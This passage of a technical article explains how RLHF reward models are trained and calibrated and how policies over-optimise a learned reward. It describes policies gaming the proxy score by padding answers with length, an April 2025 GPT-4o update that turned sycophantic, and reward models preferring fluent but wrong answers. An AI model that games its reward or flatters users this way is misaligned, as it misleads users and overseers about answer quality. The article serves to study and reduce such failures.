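# Reward scale and reward model over-optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

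## How a language model is trained against a learned reward, and what over-optimisation is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, such as writing a poem or explaining a diagnosis tactfully. People can still read two poems and say which they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a scoring function, then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. The method became famous with ChatGPT, and laboratories still use versions of it to train chat models.

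The score is only an estimate of what people want, but training adjusts the model to increase it. Past some point in training, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### From a supervised model to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained language model on example conversations so that it can answer questions. Before this step, the model only continues text. When Lambert gave one such model the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights.

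Developers then use two copies of the resulting model. They train one further, and it becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution π(y|x) over the possible answers y to a prompt x. Developers freeze the other copy as the reference policy, π_ref, and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

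The second step is to collect people's preferences. The model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and people compare them and mark which they think is better. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for much later work, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons.

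Those comparisons train the reward model. This is usually another language model with a small extra layer on top, which takes in a prompt and a complete answer and puts out a single number, r(x, y). To get from "people preferred a to b" to a number for each answer, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assigns every contestant a positive strength p and sets a's chance of beating b at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If each strength is written as e^r, dividing top and bottom by e^r(a) gives

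P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of the log-loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the formula implies a 50% chance for each and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the implied chance for that answer is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The probabilities and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither.

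### Raising the score

In the third step the policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting, with a weight β that developers set by hand. KL divergence, for one prompt, is

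KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), summed over all answers y.

The KL divergence measures how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the reference policy did, averaged on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Because the average is taken over the policy's own answers, the penalty is large when the policy gives high probability to answers the reference policy would almost never have written.

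A toy case with only two possible answers shows the trade. Suppose the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and training moves the policy to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is then 0.37 nats. If the favoured answer scores 1 and the other scores 0, the average score has gone from 0.5 to 0.9, and with β = 0.1 the penalty takes back only 0.037 of that gain. (Multiply the scores by ten and the same β restrains the policy far less.)

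Most algorithms for this step are policy-gradient methods. They rest on an identity that follows from the chain rule, since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π:

gradient of E[r] = E[ r · gradient of log π(y|x) ].

The algorithm can sample some answers, score them, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. It can also subtract a baseline from each score. A baseline is any number that does not depend on the answer, and subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make the gradient estimates much less noisy. The difference between score and baseline is called the advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with stronger updates for larger advantages in either direction. The three best-known methods differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

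Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict, at each token of an answer, the reward still to come, and uses this prediction as the baseline. It also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. With a limit of 0.2, a positive advantage no longer affects a token once the token's probability is more than 20% above its value when sampled.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does not use the second network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others.

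Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, also samples a group of answers per prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's limit on step size. In its standard form, GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages.

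Four answers to one prompt, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, come out as follows.

| Answer | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| B | 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

Both methods push D up and A and B down, and neither does anything with C, which happens to sit exactly at the average.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, regardless of the margin. Given the four answers above, it returns D whether D scored 6 or 3.1.

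### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. The general problem with optimising a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

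Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of a training run costs too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of answers. Then they optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score is called the proxy reward, and the large model's score, which stands for true quality, is called the gold reward. Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose at first and later fell. Over-optimisation, in the strict sense, is that later stage.

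Answer length is a common example. Lambert observes in *Lecture 9* that average users tend to prefer longer, more complete answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. They often are more thorough, so when a reward model fitted to people's choices gives longer answers higher scores, those scores are partly justified. But a policy can add text much more easily than insight, and once it has no more useful material, extra paragraphs may still raise the score while wasting the reader's time.

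The problem became bad enough in 2024 that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automated rankings of chat models, added corrections for length. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still adjusts the reward for length during RLHF and adds a bonus for conciseness that depends on the answer's quality.

Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on held-out examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may still earn a high proxy reward on fresh prompts, because it has learned a general way to raise this reward model's score. The fault lies in the proxy reward as a measure. Overfitting can still contribute to over-optimisation, since a reward model can overfit the comparisons it was trained on. Lambert lists this among the sources of the errors that a policy later exploits.

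Ordinary training instability is a separate problem from over-optimisation, and it is usually easy to notice. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, describes a case. The model has a component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to, and some fast implementations of it did not give the same result every time. With those implementations, performance collapsed after only a few steps of reinforcement learning, and the randomness of the policy's output dropped sharply. A slower, repeatable implementation fixed the problem, which was numerical and would have occurred even with a perfect reward.

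OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model had begun to validate almost anything a user told it. According to Lambert's account of OpenAI's post-mortem, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other training signals. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy.

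### Where laboratories still use learned rewards

Much of the reinforcement learning in current language models does not need a reward model. In mathematics a program can often check the final answer, and in coding it can run the tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they now use it for much of their work on reasoning.

Learned rewards are still used for tasks that no program can check. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report from October, describes training on these and verifiable tasks at the same time, with each sample sent to a verifier or a reward model depending on its task. Half a year earlier, for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company ran RLHF as a separate stage after training on verifiable tasks, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

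There is some evidence that conversation needs a learned reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments that varied only the prompts and the source of reward. Open-ended conversation improved only with a reward model, and its quality stayed low with a verifier whatever the prompts were.

The form of the reward model is less settled. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports replacing conventional reward models, which output only a number, with a generative reward model. This is a language model that reasons about an answer, guided by written rubrics, before grading it. Zhipu AI combines fixed rules, trained scoring networks and generative reward models. It says the scoring networks give steady signals with little compute but are easier to exploit than the generative models, which are noisier.

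The older mathematics still applies. The generative judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, outputs a number for its confidence that an answer would beat a fixed reference answer, and the policy is trained on that number. StepFun trained the judge on preference pairs with much the same log-sigmoid loss as a conventional reward model.

People choose the values of a checked reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The scores of a learned reward come from fitting a model to comparisons, which record which answer won but not by how much. Suppose the reward model had given answer D in the table a score of 4 instead of 6. The ranking would be the same, and best-of-n would return the same answer. But C would now be above the average, with an advantage of 0.67 under RLOO and 0.45 under GRPO, so training would start to make C more probable where before it left C alone.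 The sizes of the scores therefore affect every update to the policy, even though the reward model learns from data that only rank answers.

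## What the units of a reward score mean, and how to test its calibration

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a chemistry question at 1 and 3, and two answers to a request for a poem at 11 and 13. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time for both prompts. The poems' scores are ten points higher, but this doesn't mean the poems are better answers, because labellers compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Their choices therefore can't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's.

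To see this in general, take any function c(x) of the prompt and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The loss depends only on these gaps, so it is the same for every choice of c. A real reward model uses one network for all prompts, and the level of its scores probably varies systematically with the prompt, but the training loss does not favour any particular level. An average score can therefore rise because the mix of prompts has changed, so comparing two policies by their average scores requires using the same prompts for both.

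The offset c(x) does little harm in reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer, so it doesn't change which policy is best. RLOO and GRPO subtract an average of the rewards for answers to the same prompt, which removes c(x) exactly. PPO's value network has to learn to predict c(x), and large offsets can make the updates noisier until it does.

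Scores from two different reward models are not directly comparable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits a separate set of Bradley-Terry ratings for each judge, with one reference rating fixed at zero, and warns against subtracting ratings from different fits. Even if a policy gets 50 from both the proxy judge and the gold judge, the two judges may prefer different answers.

### What a gap of one point means

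Multiplying the scores changes the loss. If the gap between a pair's scores doubles from 2 to 4, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.02 when the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer, and rises from 2.13 to 4.02 when the labeller chose the other one. Because the possible increase is much larger than the possible decrease, doubling the gap lowers the average loss only if labellers choose the lower-scoring answer less than about 5% of the time.

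The best gap follows from the same trade. If a fraction p of labellers prefer a to b, and Δ is the score gap between them, the average loss is

−p · log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−Δ).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score gap Δ is sigmoid(Δ) − p. It is zero when the implied win rate, sigmoid(Δ), equals the real win rate p, which happens at Δ = log(p / (1 − p)). A score gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that people will prefer one answer to the other. The table also gives each gap in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. One point of reward equals 400 / log 10, or about 174, Elo points.

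| Score gap | Implied win rate | Odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 347 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 | 695 |

It is tempting to read a gap of 4 as "twice as much better" as a gap of 2. The data do not support that reading, because a win rate mixes how different two answers are with how consistently people judge them. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the mixture out. In their model a labeller's impression of each answer is its true reward r* plus a random error of size q, and the labeller picks whichever answer makes the better impression. With a standard choice for the shape of the error, this gives

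P(a beats b) = sigmoid( (r*(a) − r*(b)) / q ).

Choices between two answers reveal only the ratio of the true difference in quality to the size of the labellers' error. A true difference of 2 with an error size of 1 produces the same win rate as a true difference of 20 with an error size of 10. The reward scale therefore reflects label noise as much as quality, and that noise can vary from prompt to prompt. An ambiguous request may produce small reward gaps because labellers read it differently, even when the answers differ greatly in quality.

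### Labels without noise

If everybody prefers a to b, then p = 1 and log(p / (1 − p)) is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a true preference of 80% can look like 100% if only a few people vote. With three votes, there is a 51% chance of this happening, and with a single vote the observed rate is always 0% or 100%. Preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt.

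*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) cites a 1957 result on when the best-fitting scores are finite, using sports teams as an example. The scores are all finite only if the teams cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every game between them. An undefeated team breaks this condition because it can be a group by itself, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that the best fit then gives that team an infinite score. When one labeller ranks several answers, the top answer is always undefeated, so the scores would have no finite best values if the reward model could set each answer's score freely.

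A reward model uses the same weights to score every answer, so it cannot set each score independently. Training a large network may still produce weights that put every training pair in the right order, in which case statisticians call the data separable. The preferred answer in each pair then has the higher score, and multiplying all the scores by any number above 1 lowers every term of the loss. When the gap between the two scores is 4, the loss for that pair is 0.018, and when the gap is 8, it is 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by making the scores larger.

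The gap grows slowly. Once a gap Δ is large, the gradient that widens it is about e^(−Δ), so with a fixed step size each further point takes roughly 2.7 times as long as the last. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied this in linear models, where training also very slowly turns the weights towards the direction that separates the data by the widest margin. They argue that this helps explain why training can remain useful after the training error has reached zero, and even while the loss on held-out data is rising. A developer who watched only held-out accuracy might see it improve throughout and keep training.

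In practice the scores stay finite, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to underfitting and regularisation, including penalties that keep the scores in range. The scale therefore depends on how much people disagree, when training stopped and how strong the penalty was.

Ranking accuracy does not measure whether a reward model's scores are calibrated. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, and multiplying all the scores by a positive number does not change their order. For example, if a reward model orders 75% of pairs correctly and always puts the same gap between the two scores, the calibrated gap is log 3, or about 1.1, which gives an average log-loss of 0.56. With a gap of 4, the accuracy is still 75%, but the log-loss is 1.02, worse than the 0.69 of a reward model that gives every answer the same score.

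### Testing the gaps on held-out pairs

A calibration test compares the win rate that each gap implies with the rate at which people actually chose the higher-scoring answer.

1. Collect comparisons that the reward model did not train on, and divide them into a fitting set and a checking set with no prompts in common.
2. Score both answers in each pair of the fitting set. Take the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, and compute sigmoid(gap).
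3. Sort the pairs into bins by gap. In each bin, average the implied win rates and count how often the labellers chose the higher-scoring answer.
4. Find the one positive number T, called the temperature, that minimises the log-loss when sigmoid(gap / T) replaces sigmoid(gap).
5. Repeat the comparison on the checking set, using gap / T.

A made-up example with 1,000 pairs shows what an overconfident reward model looks like. For simplicity, every pair in a bin has the same gap.

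| Gap | Pairs | Implied win rate | Observed win rate | Implied win rate with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 350 | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 250 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The scores here are twice as large as the labellers' choices justify. A temperature T above 1 means the reward model is overconfident, and below 1 that it is underconfident. Dividing every reward by T corrects the scale without changing the rankings, but it also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

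Expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between the implied and observed rates, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. In the example, it is about 11 percentage points. Small bins make it unreliable. In a bin of 100 pairs with a true rate of 80%, the observed rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) warns against using the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins as the confidence. Preference datasets store each pair as "chosen" and "rejected", and the chosen answer won every pair by definition, so the observed rate would be 100% in every bin. Ordering each pair by score, as in step 2, avoids this. The same paper found that calibration error fell as label noise rose, which fits the argument about separable data, since contradictory labels stop the gaps from growing.

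*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted the temperature on 11,026 pairs and checked it on 11,535 others. If a reward model is overconfident about code and underconfident about conversation, a single temperature T may fall between the values that suit each and be wrong for both, so it makes sense to run the test separately for each kind of prompt.

Corrections that are more flexible than a temperature have drawbacks as rewards that a temperature avoids. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which fits a and b in sigmoid(a · gap + b). Unless b is zero, the probabilities before and after swapping the two answers do not add up to 100%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses histogram binning, which replaces each predicted probability with the observed rate in its bin. This brought the predictions of public reward models closer to the observed preferences, but it gives a probability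 for each pair of answers, and there may be no set of single-answer scores that reproduces all those probabilities.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic ran the basic test on its own reward models by plotting accuracy against the score gap Δ and comparing the points with the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. Anthropic typically trained for only one pass over the data, which may have kept the scores from growing much beyond what the labels supported. It had also dropped comparisons with the weakest available preference, so the results apply to pairs of answers that people could tell apart.

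If a reward model is well calibrated, a developer can convert a rise in reward into an expected win rate, but only for answers like those in the test. Anthropic stated this limit, and found serious failures when training pushed scores much higher. Even at ordinary scores, a model that is well calibrated on average can make bad errors on individual comparisons. Anthropic's researchers wrote one comparison by hand in which someone asks how the US presidential election works. One answer admits ignorance and suggests Google, while the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent one.

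### How Gao and colleagues reset their scores

The experiments that first measured over-optimisation needed corrections to both the level and the scale of the reward scores. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy had an average reward of 0. Without this shift, the curves for different proxy reward models would have started at arbitrary heights.

The proxy reward models' scores were on the wrong scale because of how Gao and colleagues made the labels. Their gold reward model always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. A gold gap of 0.1 implies a win rate of 52%, but the label recorded a certain win. The labels had no noise, so the size of the proxy scores meant little. To correct this, they fitted what was in effect a temperature, rescaling each proxy model's scores to minimise the log-loss on a validation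 set with soft labels, where the label for that pair would be 0.52 instead of 1.

They did all this after the experiments had finished. Best-of-n would have picked the same answers either way. They expected almost no effect on reinforcement learning, because their optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels a constant multiplier. This argument also depends on most of their runs having no KL penalty. When there is a penalty, multiplying the reward changes the balance between reward and penalty, and Adam cannot cancel that change.

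### Raters who use the scale differently

Some labellers are noisier than others. Suppose half of them choose the better of two answers 98% of the time and the other half pick at random. The pooled rate is 74%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.05. The careful half's labels alone would give a gap of about 4 and the random half's a gap of 0, so the fitted gap matches neither group. Such disagreement is common. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers and its hired labellers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

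Numerical ratings are also hard to pool because people use the scale differently. When scoring answers from 0 to 100, one person may keep every score between 60 and 80 while another uses the whole range. The second person's ratings then have more influence on any model fitted to the pooled scores, even if that person is no better informed.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a correction for each rater on top of a finished reward model. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. For rater j and answer i, it assumes

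rating = α_j · r(i) + β_j + error.

The slope α_j is the number of rating points that this person gives for one point of reward, and β_j is the rating they give when the reward is zero. Ordinary least squares estimates both, but many people have rated only a handful of answers, so their individual fits are noisy. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate towards the average over all raters:

final estimate = ω · (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

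Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. From Raj's figures for the offset β_j, τ² is 116 and the remaining error is about 23.5 rating points. A rater with 6 ratings then gets a weight ω of roughly 0.56, and a rater with 50 gets 0.91.

Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated answers from several language models. The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the pooled comparisons. Of the people in the dataset, 1,394 had given enough ratings to be fitted individually. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual ratings on held-out answers.

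| Correction | Error, in rating points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS cut the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for all raters. The gain shrank to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations. Predictions got worse for 28% of the raters, and with only about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than the single line. It also transferred unevenly to an experiment that treated five quality attributes as if they were raters, more than doubling the error in coherence scores for two of four base models.

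Pair accuracy was 68.34% with or without PEBS. This is what the formula predicts, because a line with a positive slope cannot reverse the order of two answers. (One rater of the 1,394 had a slightly negative slope, which changed nothing measurable.)

The headline figure is less impressive for reinforcement learning, because most of it comes from correcting offsets, which cancel when the same person compares two answers. Correcting only the offsets gave a 7.46% reduction. Adding the slope, which does change the gap between two answers' scores, contributed about one more percentage point. Raj also reports a 5.7% improvement in Bradley-Terry log-loss on held-out pairs, concentrated in a minority of raters with unusual offsets. That is puzzling, because offsets should cancel in these comparisons too.

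Raj also ran a PPO probe on PRISM, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a publicly available reward model. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0, while the run with PEBS did not collapse and finished 2.16 points higher on a separate judge's score. This result is the most relevant to over-optimisation but has the least evidence behind it. The correction for each rater is a straight line. Only its slope affects the best policy, and changing the slope acts like changing the KL coefficient. This one comparison therefore doesn't show whether fitting the raters individually mattered or whether a single well-chosen multiplier would have done as well.

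*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single score with a set of reward functions, trained so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, about 70% of the reward functions should score it higher. The method does not require data on which annotator made which choice.

### Removing a bias is a different correction

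"Reward calibration" has several meanings. In *InfAlign* (2024), a calibrated score is the answer's rank among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, so 0.9 means it beats 90% of them. Other papers use the phrase to mean removing a reward model's bias toward an irrelevant feature. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added a statement of either high or low confidence to otherwise identical answers. One reward model scored the confident version higher 2,884 times and the unconfident version higher 89 times. Dividing all the scores by a temperature T can't fix this bias, because the confident version still scores higher.

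Length is the best-studied case. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as a sum:

r(x, y) = true reward + b(length of y).

The length bias b, meaning the typical score for an answer of a given length, can be estimated from a batch of scored answers without new labels or retraining. The simple method averages the scores of answers of similar length. A better one is locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives more weight to answers close to that length. The estimate is then subtracted from each answer's score. Suppose an answer of 2,000 characters scores 3.0 and one of 500 characters scores 2.5, while typical scores at those lengths are 2.8 and 1.9. The corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so the short answer now leads by 0.4 instead of trailing by 0.5.

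On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, the regression version raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 percentage points. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22, with larger gains for models that had a stronger length bias. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised scores by an average of 2.18 points. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to label preference data for training policies, and length-adjusted win rates improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model that they tried.

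The method assumes that the true reward does not, on average, depend on length. This is doubtful because people's preference for longer answers is partly justified, so the subtraction removes deserved reward along with the bias. It also changes the gaps between scores without checking them against people's choices, so a developer who wants to read the corrected scores as win rates would still have to fit a temperature afterwards.

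## Training a reward model whose scores keep a usable range

A temperature divides every score by the same number, so it can't fix a reward model whose score gaps are too large on some prompts but not on others. Developers therefore also control the scores during training, by making fewer passes over the data, softening the labels, changing the loss, or adding a penalty on the scores. Some of these methods keep the gaps close to what the labellers' choices support, while others replace an infinite gap with a finite one that depends on a setting the developer chose.

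### How many passes over the data

OpenAI noted with InstructGPT that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can start to rise after one pass over the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, explain this with an example of three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. A has a 73% chance of winning its comparison with C, but whichever answer wins, the gap between their scores that best fits the data is infinite. If C wins, which has a 27% chance, it gets the highest score of the three, and a policy that maximises the score will learn to give only C.

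Stopping training early limits the damage. If all three scores start equal, the first gradient step moves each one in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, A wins about 731 of its comparisons with B and loses the one with C, so its net count is 461. C's is 1, which leaves A far ahead. The drawback is that these early scores depend on how often labellers saw each answer. Doubling the number of comparisons between A and B would double the gap after the first step, even if the win rate stayed the same.

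Zhu and colleagues propose updating the labels as training proceeds. After each epoch,

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · sigmoid(current gap).

Here β is a step size between 0 and 1, unrelated to the KL coefficient. For a pair that appears once, the score gap has hardly moved from zero, so the label drifts towards 0.5 before the gap can grow. For a pair with many comparisons, the gap grows to match the observed win rate first. But the same analysis shows that the labels and gaps stop changing only when every label is 0.5 and every gap is zero, so this method also depends on stopping training in time.

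They tested it with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller reward models as proxies. With the ordinary loss, the proxies began to overfit after one or two epochs, and PPO over-optimised the policy within a few thousand steps. With updated labels, the gold reward kept rising. In both cases they used the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping alone did not prevent over-optimisation.

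### Soft labels

A soft label is an estimate p of the share of people who would prefer answer a, whereas a hard label records only that a won. The pair counts as a win for a with weight p and a win for b with weight 1 − p, so the loss is smallest at the calibrated gap, Δ = log(p / (1 − p)). A label of 0.7 gives a gap of 0.85.

Developers can estimate p by asking several people and taking the share who chose a, which is one of the methods in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). This multiplies the cost of labelling, and a unanimous panel still gives a label of 1 and an infinite gap. Adding one imaginary vote for each side keeps the gap finite. For example, three votes out of three become four out of five, which gives a gap of 1.39. Using existing reward models to estimate p is cheaper, but the new model then learns their errors, including any overconfidence.

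Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses, describes reward models trained with soft labels and a strict limit on epochs. Cohere found that its reward models memorised the comparisons, and that a second epoch on the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". It therefore trained them in two stages on different data. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, for one epoch. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons and a much lower learning rate. Some second-stage labels were based on how strongly people preferred one response, and others came from ensembles. The most trusted comparisons got a fixed label of 0.999, or 0.5 for a tie.

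A label of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of 6.9 between the two answers' rewards. A label of 0.99 would have given 4.6, and there is no obvious way to choose between them from a single comparison, so Cohere partly set the reward scale by hand for its best data. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, which measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels did not help a reward model separate similar answers on ambiguous pairs. Adding a margin to the loss helped slightly.

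### Margins and weights

Labellers can often say whether an answer is slightly better or much better. Two common losses turn that grade into a number m:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m · log sigmoid(Δ).

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares them on a set of example gaps. These are the values for a strong preference, with m = 3. A negative gap means the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

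| Score gap | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

With a margin of 3, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points has the same loss as a pair with equal scores under the ordinary loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that a loss this high can move the model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss is low for that pair and concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. It may also be more robust to labelling errors, because it gives less weight to slight preferences, where these errors are more common.

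A margin also means that score gaps no longer match win rates. If 75% of people prefer a to b, the ordinary loss has its minimum at a gap of 1.1. With a margin of 1 on every label, the minimum moves to about 1.8, which implies a win rate of 86%. The scaled loss keeps the gap at 1.1 if everyone reports the same strength of preference. If strengths differ, it counts stronger preferences as extra votes. For example, if two people strongly prefer a (m = 3) and one slightly prefers b (m = 1), the vote is 6 to 1 and the gap is 1.79. If each person's vote counted equally, the gap would be 0.69.

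The focal ranking loss narrows score gaps, whereas a margin widens them. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½))^γ, where P is the model's implied probability for the labelled winner. With γ = 2, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 2 contributes a loss of 0.007 instead of 0.13, so easy pairs soon have little effect on training. The drawback is that the model becomes underconfident. For example, a pair with a true win rate of 95% ends up with a gap that implies about 84%.

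Replacing binary preferences with finer grades does not by itself limit the scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits graded preferences by learning thresholds alongside the scores, and proves that the loss can become arbitrarily small as the scores and thresholds grow together. With a penalty on the thresholds, scores settled at roughly 0 to 2 for chosen answers and −2 to −4 for rejected ones.

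### Centring penalties

The losses above depend only on the differences between scores, so none of them fixes the scores' absolute level. This is a problem when developers combine reward models. Suppose one model scores two answers at 5 and 6, and a second scores them at −1 and −3. If developers take the lower score for each answer as a precaution, the result is −1 and −3, and the first model has no influence.

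*Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of such ensembles, adds a centring penalty for each pair:

penalty = η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

If the two scores are s + Δ/2 and s − Δ/2, the penalty equals 4ηs², so it moves the midpoint s to zero without changing the gap Δ. For separate pairs, this does not harm accuracy or calibration.

Rankings are different, because each answer appears in several pairs. Summed over all the pairs among K answers, the penalty is

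η · [ (K − 2) · Σ r² + (Σ r)² ].

The first term disappears when K is 2. With four answers, it penalises the size of every score, so a coefficient that was harmless for separate pairs also compresses the gaps between scores. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, describes the penalty as optional and off by default, and gives 0.01 as an example coefficient.

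An older approach is to rescale the reward model after training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) normalises the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's answers to all the prompts. That variance includes differences between prompts, which carry no information about preferences, so two reward models with the same overall variance can have very different score gaps between answers to the same prompt.

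### Keeping scores inside a fixed range

A logarithmic barrier limits the scores directly. For a range from −5 to 5, it adds to the loss

λ · −( log(r + 5) + log(5 − r) )

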